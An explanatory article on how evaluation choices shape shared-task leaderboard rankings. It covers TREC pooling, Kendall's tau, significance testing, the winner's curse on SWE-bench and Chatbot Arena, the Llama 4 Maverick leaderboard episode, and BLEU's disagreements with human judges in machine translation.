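# How metrics and test data change which systems win shared-task leaderboards

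## How a shared task produces a ranking

A shared task is a research competition in which teams run their systems on common test data and an organiser scores the results. The systems might transcribe speech, translate news articles or outline tumours in brain scans. The term "shared task" is most common in research on human language. Medical imaging researchers usually say "challenge", and researchers in other fields say "benchmark" or "evaluation campaign". The organiser normally publishes a leaderboard, which ranks the systems by their score on one test. Some leaderboards close when the event ends, and others stay open to new entries for years.

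Teams often cite a high place in a shared task to persuade funding agencies of their excellence, as Parra Escartín, Reijers and colleagues (2017) observe in *Ethical Considerations in NLP Shared Tasks*. In medicine, a high place also affects which papers journals accept and which algorithms may reach the clinic, according to Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018) in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*. So it matters whether the winner would still have won if the organiser had scored the same outputs by another rule or picked other test cases. A re-examination is a study that recomputes a published ranking after changing one step of the evaluation.

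### From speech tests to open leaderboards

The modern practice took shape in American speech research. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) recalls that Charles Wayne restarted government funding for the field in the mid-1980s by emphasising evaluation. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) describes one of the first tests, held under DARPA, the US defence research agency. Two sites, Carnegie Mellon University and the company BBN, ran their speech recognisers on sets of 100 recorded sentences. The original plan was for 1,200 sentences, but the participants agreed that this was more than they needed and would take too long to process. The rules also had to define a word, counting "HONG-KONG" as one and "BERING STRAIT" as two. Each site could use its own scoring software within general requirements. Rescoring is about as old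 as the shared task, since the sites afterwards sent their data to the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which used them to try out alternative scoring software.

Research on document search had common test collections well before that, but they were small. The most widely used one, from the 1960s, had 1,400 documents and 225 queries. Harman, in *Overview of TREC-1*, complained that in thirty years of experiments, research groups had made no concerted effort to compare results on the same data with the same scoring. To address this, NIST started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which first met in November 1992 with 25 participating groups. Harman wanted a million documents of half a dozen types, when most work used hundreds or thousands. Language Log's *TREC* (2025) describes the scramble to get them, mostly as truckloads of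 magnetic tape.

TREC still runs every year. Participation peaked at 121 groups in 2011 and was 73 in 2025, according to *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* (Soboroff and Awad, 2026). NIST ranks the submissions but plays down the contest. Its guide for newcomers, *TREC Lingo*, says that nobody "wins" TREC and that participants may not use their results in advertising.

Other fields took up the format over the next fifteen years. NIST opened evaluation series for speaker recognition in 1996 and machine translation in 2001. SENSEVAL, the forerunner of today's SemEval workshops on the meaning of words and sentences, began in 1998. The Conference on Natural Language Learning (CoNLL) started its shared tasks in 1999, and the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) was running ten by 2016. The turning point in medical imaging came in 2007, when the MICCAI conference hosted its first "grand challenge".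 Maier-Hein and colleagues counted 150 imaging challenges, with 549 tasks in total, by the end of 2016. The number of shared tasks in language research also kept growing, and three conferences hosted 67 between them in 2020 (Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues, 2021, *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks*).

Open leaderboards grew out of the resources that shared tasks left behind. According to NIST's *About TREC*, TREC's test collections and scoring software remain available after each conference so that organisations can evaluate their own systems "at any time". An open leaderboard keeps the data and metric fixed and lets anyone add a result to an ongoing ranking.

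From 2018 on, developers could train one general language model, such as BERT or GPT, and apply it to many tasks with a little adaptation. Papers began to print tables with a column for each task. Church and Hestness compare a reader confused by such a table to a computer buyer in the 1990s trying to work out what each of many test results meant. The hardware industry responded with SPEC, a common suite of tests that combines many results into one average. Leaderboards that rank language models by their average over many tasks do the same. Open leaderboards lack a shared task's deadline. TREC releases its final queries two or three weeks before submissions are due, whereas a developer using an open leaderboard can often adjust a model, submit again and check whether the score improved.

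### The chain from task to rank

Turning an idea for a task into a ranking of systems takes six steps, and at each step the organiser must make a choice that could reasonably have been different. TREC's classic search task is a good running example.

The organiser begins with the **task definition**, which sets out what systems must produce and what they may use. In the TREC task, a system receives a written statement of what a user wants to know, called a topic, and returns a list of documents with the most promising first. Participants may turn the topic into a search query automatically or by hand, and Soboroff and Awad warn that comparing the two takes care because they require such different amounts of human effort. Differences in training data also make systems hard to compare. Many shared tasks used to have a "closed" track, where teams trained only on the organiser's data, and an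 "open" track without that limit. In *Sharing Is Caring*, Nissim, Abzianidze and colleagues (2017) reviewed about 100 shared tasks and found closed tracks in decline, since nearly every good system now contains a component trained on outside text. In imaging, 85% of the tasks that Maier-Hein and colleagues examined gave no instruction on whether teams could add their own training data. A team in such a task may come first because it had more data, which the leaderboard will not show.

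The **test data** varies widely in size. TREC-1 used 50 test topics and about two gigabytes of text. Test sets in imaging challenges are much smaller because expert annotation is expensive. The median task has 20 test cases, and some have just one. With 20 cases, a single scan that a system gets badly wrong makes up a twentieth of its average score. To estimate how much a ranking depends on which cases were chosen, researchers usually use the bootstrap, which redraws the test cases at random many times and ranks the systems again each time.

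To score the outputs, the organiser then needs either an **answer key** written in advance or human judges to assess them afterwards. A key written in advance is easy to reuse but can be too narrow. Church and Hestness give the example of a photograph in which "baseball cap", "cap", "green hat" and "hat" are all fair labels, but the key contains only one, so the others count as wrong. Judging afterwards avoids this problem, but the resulting key depends on who took part.

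TREC judges documents after systems have submitted their results, using a method called pooling. In 1992 NIST took the top 100 documents from each submitted result list (a "run"), merged them into one pool per topic and gave each pool to a single assessor, who marked every document relevant or not. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant. This could penalise a system that finds relevant documents no other system found, and the information-retrieval researcher Justin Zobel tested by how much. Zobel deleted from the answer key the relevant documents that only one run had contributed, then rescored that run as though it had never been in the pool. Soboroff and Awad report that, for the 1996 collection, having its own finds in the key raised a run's score by 0.5% on average and by 3.5% at most. They also report that by 2005 some collections had grown so large relative to the pools that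 one common type of document filled the pools, and runs that favoured other types got unfairly low scores.

The **metric** turns a system's output into a number. The two basic metrics for search are precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that the system returned. Both depend on how many of the top results are counted. If a topic has only four relevant documents, even a perfect system cannot score above 0.4 for precision over the first ten results. NIST's scoring program, trec_eval, prints about 85 numbers for each run, and the organiser chooses which one determines the ranking. Metrics are less standardised in imaging. Maier-Hein and colleagues found 97 different metrics in use, about half of them in only one task, and in 77% of tasks the organisers gave no reason for their choice.

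**Aggregation** combines the scores on single cases into one figure. TREC averages over topics and weights each topic equally, on the reasoning that all users matter equally. Weighting each relevant document equally instead would let topics with hundreds of relevant documents dominate. Most imaging organisers average the scores and then rank the systems, but a few rank the systems on every case and then average the ranks, which can produce a different winner from the same scores.

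The last step is to **rank** the systems. Organizers choose whether to do this, and only 39% of the imaging tasks produced a final ranking. Those who do rank systems seldom say how certain the order is. Church and Hestness note that leaderboards rarely include error bars, so first and second place look the same whether they are a tenth of a point apart or ten points apart.

### What a later researcher needs

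The material needed to re-examine a ranking depends on which step changes. Trying another way of averaging requires only the scores on each test case. Using another metric or a corrected answer key requires the systems' outputs and the scoring code, since small differences in how a program treats blank answers or punctuation can change a score. New test data is the most demanding change, because the researcher must be able to run the systems again. A few organisers plan for this. Nissim and colleagues mention the PAN series of shared tasks, where teams run their software on the test data through an evaluation platform called TIRA.

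TREC results are unusually easy to re-examine because TREC keeps nearly everything. NIST's *Call for Participation* (2026) states that NIST archives all submitted results under the name of the organisation that sent them. For a search run from 2010, NIST's *Runs* page links to the raw submission and to score summaries from three different programs. For other shared tasks, researchers have to ask the organisers for results. Maier-Hein and colleagues wrote to the organisers of all 14 image segmentation challenges held in 2015, in which algorithms traced the outline of an organ or a lesion. They requested every algorithm's results on every test case, recomputed with a common set of metrics, and the organisers of 13 challenges could supply them. They excluded tasks with fewer than three algorithms or only one test case, and one task that a metric did not fit, which left 56 tasks. Published descriptions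 would not have been enough, since 96% of imaging tasks reported their metric but only 26% reported their evaluation software and 18% reported how they had treated missing results.

Judgments are harder to reuse when systems write text. TREC assessors now score a generated report by checking which of a list of required facts its sentences cover. An assessor's judgment of a document can be reused when a new system retrieves that document, but a new system's report contains sentences that nobody has judged. Soboroff and Awad concede that current methods for these tasks "do not create reusable test collections". Outputs already judged can still be rescored, but a later system can't be compared with them until its own output is judged.

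### Kendall's tau

Once there are two rankings of the same systems, an old one and a recomputed one, the usual way to compare them is Kendall's tau. It looks at every possible pair of systems and asks whether the two rankings put that pair in the same order. Leaving ties aside,

tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs.

Identical rankings give 1, and a complete reversal gives −1. A value around 0 means that knowing one ranking helps little in guessing the other.

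Ten systems form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. If the re-examination moves the last system to first place and leaves the other nine in their old order, the 9 pairs that include the promoted system flip and the other 36 stay the same. Tau is then (36 − 9) / 45 = 0.6, which is well above zero even though every system's rank has changed.

Swapping only first and second place changes the winner but flips just 1 pair, so tau is 43/45, or about 0.96. If the top five stay in place and the bottom five reverse order, 10 pairs flip and tau is about 0.56, lower than in either of the other cases, although the winner is the same as before. Tau also depends on the number of systems. With 50 systems instead of ten, a jump from last to first leaves tau at 0.92.

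Tau can therefore be high even when the winner changes, because it gives the pair at the top no more weight than the pair at the bottom. In one segmentation task, Maier-Hein and colleagues found that the algorithm ranked tenth and last came first after they replaced one metric with a close variant. They also reported critical changes of rank in comparisons where tau was as high as 0.74 and 0.85. Tau is a sensible summary for someone who wants to know whether a test broadly separates strong systems from weak ones, but someone deciding which system to use, or which team to credit, should look at first place separately. Some studies instead report Spearman's correlation, which is calculated from the rank numbers themselves and so falls more for one long jump than for several short ones. It is about 0.45 for the last-to-first example.

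### What can happen to a ranking

Scores can change without changing the ranking. A stricter answer key, for example, might lower every system's score by five points. The published scores would then have overstated how good the systems are, but the comparison between them would still hold. Search evaluation has relied on this stability for decades. Assessors disagree with each other, and even with their own earlier judgments, about which documents are relevant, but Soboroff and Awad maintain that the comparison between retrieval methods stays stable when the judgments change.

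In other cases the order changes. How much this matters depends on where in the table it happens and how large the original gaps were. Two systems with nearly equal scores may trade places after any change, and we learn little about either from the swap. If a system drops from first to seventh, its lead depended on the step the researcher altered.

A ranking also loses its meaning when all the systems fall to chance. Suppose ten systems score between 70% and 85% on a test of yes-or-no questions, where guessing earns 50%, and then between 48% and 52% on a rebuilt version. Sorting still puts one of them first, and tau between the old and new lists can still be calculated and may even be fairly high by luck, but the new order is mostly noise. The original scores may have come from some pattern in the old data rather than from the skill in the task's name. That would be a problem of construct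 validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability it is named for. Or the rebuilt test may just be too hard for all the systems. Tau and the new scores alone can't show which explanation is right, so one has to look at what the researcher changed in the data.

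## Testing whether a gap between systems exceeds chance

A re-examination of a shared task has to start by measuring how much the ranking would change by chance, because the organiser's test cases are only one sample of the suitable cases. If the winner drops to third when a researcher corrects the answer key, another sample might have put it third even under the old key. If redrawing the test cases reorders the systems as much as the correction did, the systems were too close for this test to separate, and the new order is weak evidence of which is better. The correction may still settle who should have won the prize, since that depends only on the cases actually used.

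### The standard error of a score

When every answer is simply right or wrong, a system's score is its accuracy p, the share of n items it got right. The standard error is the typical distance between that score and the accuracy the system would have on an unlimited supply of similar items:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a system that gets 70% of 500 items right, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. The measured score falls within two standard errors of the true one about 95% of the time, so the margin is 4 points either way. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, halving it takes four times as many items. At the same accuracy, a right-or-wrong test with only 20 cases, the median for imaging challenges, would have a standard error of about 10 points.

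The formula assumes that items are independent. If a test has ten questions about one passage, a system that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

### Comparing two systems on the same items

When two systems answer the same items, the gap between their scores depends only on the items that one got right and the other got wrong. An unusually hard sample lowers both scores but leaves the gap much the same. Checking whether the two systems' margins of error overlap wastes information because it ignores the fact that they answered the same items.

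In a hypothetical test of 500 items, system A alone is right on 36 and system B alone is right on 24, so A leads by 12 items, or 2.4 percentage points. If the systems were equally good, each of these 60 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 36 to 24, in either direction, would occur about 15% of the time. Researchers usually require less than 5% before they call a difference statistically significant, which here would take a split of at least 39 to 21, a gap of 3.6 points. Statisticians call this method McNemar's test.

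The test result depends on how many items the two systems disagree on, as well as on the size of the gap. If they had disagreed on only 12 items and A had been right on all of them, A's lead would still be 2.4 points, but chance would produce a split that uneven only once in 2,048 tries. Someone with only the two published accuracies can't tell these cases apart, which is another reason for organisers to keep the item-by-item results.

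Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues (2021) point out in *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* that failing to find a significant difference doesn't prove two systems are equal, because the test may have had too few cases. Comparing many systems makes the opposite mistake likely. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, and at the 5% threshold nine or ten would, on average, look significantly different even if all twenty systems were equally good. Wiesenfarth and colleagues recommend a stricter test such as Holm's procedure, which compares the smallest of the 190 p-values with 0.05/190, the next with 0.05/189 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

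### Redrawing the test cases

To measure how secure a system's rank is, which pairwise tests don't directly show, researchers bootstrap the whole ranking. They redraw the test cases perhaps 1,000 times. Each redraw has as many cases as the original test, but some cases appear more than once and others not at all. Recomputing the ranking on each redraw gives every system a spread of ranks, and the middle 95% of them forms an interval. The procedure works with any metric and any aggregation rule because it repeats the organiser's own calculations.

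Wiesenfarth and colleagues use two invented challenges, each with five algorithms and 50 test cases, to show why rankings should be tested against chance. In the first, they drew the best algorithm's scores from between 0.9 and 1, the next one's from between 0.8 and 0.9, and so on down. In the second, they drew all five algorithms' scores from the same distribution, so any difference was due to chance. Both challenges produced the same ranking. Every bootstrap sample from the first challenge reproduced that ranking, with a Kendall's tau of 1, while tau varied widely across samples from the second.

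These values of tau can serve as a baseline for a re-examination. If redraws typically agree with the published ranking at a tau of about 0.8, a corrected answer key that gives 0.85 has changed the ranking no more than fresh test cases would. A tau of 0.4 would need an explanation other than the choice of test cases. It also helps to count how often the winner stays first.

The bootstrap resamples only the data the organiser collected. So if every scan came from one hospital, a narrow rank interval does not show that the ranking would hold at another.

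### The winner's curse

The winning system's score is too high on average, because a system is more likely to come first on a test that happens to suit it. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize's value.

If 20 systems would each get exactly 70% right in the long run, and each is tested on 500 items, their scores have a standard error of about 2 points. If the systems' errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be on average 1.87 standard errors above 70%, or nearly 74%. The lowest will be around 66%. The scores would therefore span almost 8 points even though the systems are equally able.

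In practice the errors aren't independent, because all the systems are tested on the same items and tend to fail the same hard ones. If each pair disagreed on only 60 of the 500 items, as in the earlier example, the winner's excess would shrink to about 2 points, which is still large compared with the margins by which new systems often take the lead.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the effect on real leaderboards. ("SOTA" means "state of the art", the usual claim for a top score.) Their main case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects on GitHub. They used the results of 173 systems as of February 2026, each a language model combined with software that lets it work on code.

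An ordinary bootstrap handles near-ties poorly because it treats observed score gaps as real, even when they are mostly luck. Xu and colleagues therefore drew fewer tasks each time, 268 instead of 500, so that luck outweighed the small gaps. In each of 5,000 redraws, they took the system that came first and calculated how far its score in the redraw exceeded its score on the full test. They averaged this excess and multiplied it by √(268/500), or about 0.73, to correct for the extra noise in the smaller samples. The result is an estimate of how much of the published top score is due to selection.

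Two systems shared first place on SWE-bench Verified with 79.2%, and a third had 78.8%, a difference of two tasks. In the redraws, the two leaders took 30.5% and 29.0% of first places, and the third system took 26.4%. Both leaders' rank intervals, which cover 80% of the redraws, ran from 1 to 6. Xu and colleagues then grouped systems into tiers, adding the next system down as long as all the intervals in the tier still shared a rank. Thirteen systems fell into the leading tier, a number that rises to 24 with 95% intervals.

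The winners' estimated excess is 0.90 points in the main analysis and 1.12 in a robustness check. In that check, allowing for correlated results on tasks from the same project made little difference. The top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Some of these smaller rises may have been real improvements, but the scores alone are weak evidence of that.

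Xu and colleagues applied the same method to 13 other benchmarks, covering customer service, instruction following and other skills. A selection shows how much the results vary:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Top score (%) | Corrected (%) | Systems in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.67 | 71.17 | 9 |
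| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 98.07 | 1 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |

The two largest corrections are for the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks. A small benchmark can still have a clear winner if one system is far enough ahead, as in Tau2 Telecom. In 12 of the 14 benchmarks, the leading tier held more than one system.

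To check the correction, they picked a winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored it on the other half. The average discrepancy between the two scores across the benchmarks was 2.38 points, and the correction reduced it to 0.73. The correction can also subtract too much. In a simulation with two systems whose true success rates were 50% and 60%, the better one almost always won, so its score was inflated by less than 0.01 points, but the method subtracted about 0.18. The correction accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for a developer who enters many versions of a system and reports the best.

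### Choosing the best of several submissions

A team that submits 50 times and counts its best result has 50 chances to be lucky. *Official SemEval Task 8 ranking announcement* (Jurgens, 2022) explains how the organisers of a SemEval 2022 task on multilingual news allowed for this in their final ranking. They drew five of each team's 50 most recent submissions at random, took the best of the five and ranked the teams on that score. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged each team's ranks. Only a handful of teams changed position, so extra submissions had made little difference here. The organisers could check this because they had every submission's score.

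Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for language models that started in 2023, gives outsiders much less information. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operators fit a Bradley–Terry model to millions of these votes. It gives each language model a score, and the difference between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other. A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of votes, and one with a 10-point lead between 51% and 52%.

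*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million battles and 243 models and found that some companies tested many unreleased variants on the site under false names and could then publish only the best one. Meta had 27 variants on the main leaderboard in the month before it released its Llama 4 models. Google had 10 over three months, and no academic lab had any. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

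To see how much scores could differ by chance, researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the leaderboard's operators. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two deliberately different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the gain from testing many variants, but their paper reports it inconsistently. Its summary of findings gives about 100 points for 10 variants, while the detailed account gives about 50 points for 20.

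The operators, now a company called Arena, replied that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants' scores vary, a number the researchers had picked arbitrarily. Arena calculated that a provider testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes gains about 11 points, and that the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in after release. It added that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so their scores don't really differ.

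Arena's figure is plausible for variants of equal quality. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of roughly 6 points, and the best of 50 equal variants would score about 14 points too high on average. For 10 variants to produce a 100-point gain, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than voting noise would produce. But the overlap between the identical copies doesn't answer the objection, because a provider exploits that noise by keeping the higher score. Where models have similar scores, even an 11-point gain can move one up several places.

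If the variants really differ, private testing also lets the provider learn which one Arena's voters like best, and fresh votes won't remove this effect. Arena regards this as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues object that a company with 27 tries can overtake one that has a stronger set of models but enters only once.

The researchers raised a similar concern about data, because providers can collect the prompts that users send to their models. Google's and OpenAI's models appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, against at most 3.3% for the start-up Reka. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from none to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as the judge. The experiment suggests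 that training on Arena data helps a model with similar prompts, but the size of the gain among human voters is unknown.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. The testing itself was not, because LMSYS (2024), which ran the site at the time, had published rules in March 2024 for testing unreleased models anonymously and giving the results privately to the provider. However, in its reply to the paper, Arena promised to "explicitly state" that providers could test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had left this unclear.

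### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, the same leaderboard had a problem that more votes could not have fixed, because people had voted on a different model from the one Meta released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made clear that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta's launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, had credited the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick.

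That version ranked second. When the operators tested the standard release, it came 32nd, according to The Decoder (2025), which noted that many of the score differences on the leaderboard were marginal. Because the scores were so close, the fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in performance. Still, the two rankings belong to different models, and a reader who chose the public Maverick because of the second-place ranking would have been misled however precise the score was.

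### Arena's rules in late 2026

*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's annualised revenue from paid evaluations had reached $100 million by June 2026. Arena's rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, now address the Maverick problem. A provider that wants a score listed before a model's official release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the released model.

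Arena also flags scores that luck in private testing may have inflated. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 it has marked a model's score as "preliminary" if the model was first tested anonymously, until enough new votes arrive after release. The rules don't define "enough". In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena had proposed 2,000 votes, and only for providers that tested more than 10 models in parallel.

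In November 2025 Arena began to show a range of possible ranks beside each model's position. It defines a model's best rank as one plus the number of models whose whole margin of error lies above that model's, and its worst rank as one plus the number whose margin reaches above the bottom of that model's. This rule is cautious because two equally precise scores must be about 3.9 standard errors apart before their 95% margins stop overlapping, while a direct test of the difference would need only about 2.8.

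Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had asked. It has not adopted their proposals to publish every variant's score permanently or to limit private variants, for example to three at a time. Providers can still test several variants "subject to our system's constraints", withdraw any of them and receive the results privately, so outsiders can't make the kind of adjustment that the SemEval organisers made.

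## Rescoring the same outputs with another metric

When a researcher changes only the metric, any change in the systems' ranking comes from the metric. Deciding which ranking to believe is harder. Machine translation offers the most evidence on this, because its evaluation campaigns have often had people judge the same outputs that automatic metrics scored.

### How BLEU scores a translation

BLEU, a metric IBM researchers introduced in 2002, gives higher scores to translations that share more short runs of words with human translations. A run of n words is called an n-gram, and BLEU normally counts runs of one to four words.

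*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) uses the example of a machine-translated sentence that starts well, with "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane", but ends with the garbled "which will to Miami, Florida". Four human translations serve as references.

With punctuation marks counted as words, the output has 18 words, and 15 of them match a word in the references. It also contains 17 two-word sequences, of which 10 match, 16 three-word sequences, of which 5 match, and 15 four-word sequences, of which 3 match. BLEU caps the credit for each n-gram, so a system can't gain by repeating "to Miami" over and over. The four shares are the n-gram precisions, and BLEU takes their geometric mean:

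(15/18 × 10/17 × 5/16 × 3/15)^(1/4) ≈ 0.42

If any one precision is zero, the whole product is zero, and this could easily happen when scoring a single sentence. In practice, BLEU therefore adds up the matches over the entire test set before dividing.

Precision alone would favour a system that outputs only the few words most likely to be correct. BLEU therefore applies a brevity penalty, which compares the length of the output, c, with the length of the closest reference, r. If c is greater than r, there is no penalty. Otherwise, BLEU multiplies the score by e^(1 − r/c). In the example, the closest reference also has 18 words, so the multiplier is 1 and the score stays at 0.42. If the closest reference had 20 words, the multiplier would be about 0.89.

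BLEU checks word order only through the longer n-grams, so one can cut the output wherever two neighbouring words don't appear together in a reference and shuffle the pieces without losing a match. The example sentence splits into eight pieces, which gives 8! = 40,320 orders that score at least as well as the original. One of them begins "which will he was, when taken". Words that don't match any reference can also be replaced without lowering the score. Callison-Burch and colleagues point out that "black" and "helicopters" would score as well as "when" and "taken".

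No serious system would produce most of these sentences, so the argument shows only that BLEU could misrank systems. BLEU did misrank systems in a competition the year before.

### A winner that BLEU ranked sixth

In the Arabic-to-English part of its 2005 evaluation, NIST (2005) gave Google the highest BLEU score, 0.5131. Four other entries scored between 0.43 and 0.47, and the British company Linear B came sixth with 0.4300. Human judges ranked Linear B first. Two English speakers rated each translated sentence from 1 to 5, first for fluency and then, after seeing a reference translation, for how much of the reference's meaning it conveyed (adequacy).

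One sentence shows how BLEU and the human judges differed. In the reference translation, Iran's Kharazi would boycott a conference. The system that BLEU ranked second produced a garbled translation that left out the boycott, while Linear B wrote that Kharrazi "will not attend". The garbled version matched 27 single words and 10 four-word sequences, against 24 and 12 for Linear B, so the two differed little under BLEU. The judges gave the garbled version 3 and 2 for adequacy and gave Linear B 5 and 4.

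However, Linear B's entry combined machine translation with human editing. People who knew no Arabic chose among the program's alternative phrases, edited the English, and used search engines to check the spelling of names. NIST listed the entry in a separate table and warned that it was not directly comparable with the others. The 2006 critique's first author, Callison-Burch, had written the system's description for the evaluation, so he was defending an entry he knew well.

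BLEU scores correlate much more strongly with human scores when the Linear B entry is left out. R² is the share of the variation in human scores that a straight-line fit to the BLEU scores accounts for. Removing Linear B from the seven judged entries raises it from 0.14 to 0.87 for adequacy and from 0.002 to 0.742 for fluency.

The human help is a good reason not to call Linear B the best translation system. It is a weaker defence of BLEU, which is computed only from the text and should give a good translation a high score however it was produced. The other six entries were also unusually alike. All were statistical systems that translated phrase by phrase and were trained on the same collection of translations, and most were tuned to raise their BLEU scores. Among these similar systems, BLEU scores agreed well with the judges' assessments.

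Callison-Burch and colleagues then ran a test without human editing. They compared Systran, a commercial program built on hand-written rules, with two statistical systems on French-to-English translation. They trained one of the statistical systems on only 1/64 of the available text so that its BLEU score would be close to Systran's but still higher. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and Systran did far better than its BLEU score implied.

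The same thing happened across a whole shared task the next year. Koehn (2007), in *Evaluating Evaluation*, reported on a WMT campaign in which more than 100 judges made over 81,000 judgments of 88 submissions. The judges ranked Systran first 32% of the time, while a set of 11 automatic metrics did so 2% of the time. The judges ranked the University of Edinburgh's statistical system first 20% of the time, and the metrics did so 41% of the time. Koehn worked at Edinburgh, so the human judgments went against his own university's system.

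The gap also depended on the text. For English to French in 2006, BLEU undervalued Systran on text similar to the statistical systems' training data. On text from other sources, Systran had the best BLEU and human scores. This is probably because the statistical systems had learned the usual wording of their training text, which the references shared, an advantage they lost on unfamiliar text.

A metric based on meaning did better on these cases. It checked whether the output gave each verb the same participants as the reference, such as who accused whom. On the 2005 NIST data, its correlation with the judges' scores was between 0.6 and 0.7, compared with 0.06 for BLEU. The Linear B result was therefore partly due to a flaw in BLEU that using a different metric could correct.

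### Outliers that flatter a metric

An unusual system can make a metric look bad, as Linear B did with BLEU, but it can also make a metric look much better than it is. This is because researchers usually validate metrics with Pearson's correlation, which a single extreme point can dominate.

Suppose nine systems are of similar quality, and their metric scores are uncorrelated with their human scores. Both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1. If a tenth system scores 10 points below the average of the other nine on both, the correlation over all ten systems is 90/99, or about 0.91, even though the metric is useless for choosing among the nine that anyone would consider using.

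Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found real cases of this in the results of WMT 2019. For English to German, BLEU's correlation with human scores was 0.97 over all 22 systems, but 0.81 without two very poor ones. The correlation for YiSi-2, which compares the translation with the source text instead of a reference, fell from 0.92 to −0.01.

Outliers can also lower a metric's correlation with human scores. For English to Russian, YiSi-2 gave a high score to a poor system, and removing that system raised the metric's correlation from −0.77 to 0.13. Mathur and colleagues used only the human scores to choose which systems to remove. They divided each system's distance from the median score by a robust estimate of the spread and dropped systems for which the result was above 2.5. They did not drop systems merely because the metric and the judges disagreed about them, since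 a test of the metric is supposed to find those disagreements.

They also measured how often a difference in BLEU between two systems reflects a difference that people can see, using 1,362 comparisons across all language pairs. When the BLEU difference was statistically significant but no more than 3 points (on a scale of 0 to 100), judges found no significant difference in more than half of the system pairs. Researchers at the time commonly announced improvements of 1 or 2 points. Even at 3 to 5 points, about a quarter of the system pairs were of similar quality. When the BLEU difference was not significant, judges still found a significant difference in half of the system pairs.

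Mathur and colleagues recommended replacing BLEU with newer metrics while keeping human judgment as the standard. Human judgment is also imperfect, and when experts later re-judged WMT 2020 outputs, the human ranking changed. Mathur and colleagues' advice to move to better metrics was still sensible given the evidence in 2019, but they couldn't anticipate how developers would use those metrics.

### Systems that optimise the metric

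A translation system can produce many candidate translations of a sentence and use a metric to choose one. In quality-estimation reranking, the metric scores each candidate against the source text, and the system outputs the highest-scoring one. In Minimum Bayes Risk decoding, the metric scores each candidate using the other candidates as references, and the system outputs the one that best matches the rest.

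Both methods can improve translations, but they also produce a winner's curse within each sentence, similar to the one that affects leaderboards. A candidate's metric score reflects both its quality and the metric's error, so the top-scoring candidate tends to be one whose score overstates its quality. If the organiser then uses the same metric, that error counts in the system's favour. Adding more test sentences won't remove this bias, because the same selection happens in each one.

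For WMT's 2024 campaign, the organisers built an automatic ranking from two metrics, MetricX, which uses a reference, and CometKiwi, which doesn't. They chose metrics with different underlying models to limit bias, rescaled each metric's scores to run from 1 to the number of systems, and averaged the two. When they released this ranking early to help participants write their papers, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) said in *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* that the human ranking would supersede it.

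Automatic metrics ranked Unbabel-Tower70B, from the translation company Unbabel, first in all 11 language pairs. According to *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024), it won only 8 by human judgment, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 9. A system won a language pair if it was in the top group that statistical tests couldn't separate, which is easier than ranking first outright. Unbabel's system was still the best that any participant submitted, so the metrics had exaggerated a real strength. Kocmi and colleagues thought the likely cause was that Unbabel had used COMET, the family of metrics that includes CometKiwi, in Minimum Bayes Risk decoding.

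The gap was larger the following year. Before the human results were in, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published automatic scores in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that put Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair. They warned that these scores might favour systems that rerank their outputs. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) reported that human judges placed Shy-hunyuan-MT considerably below the top systems and that Gemini 2.5 Pro won 14 language pairs.

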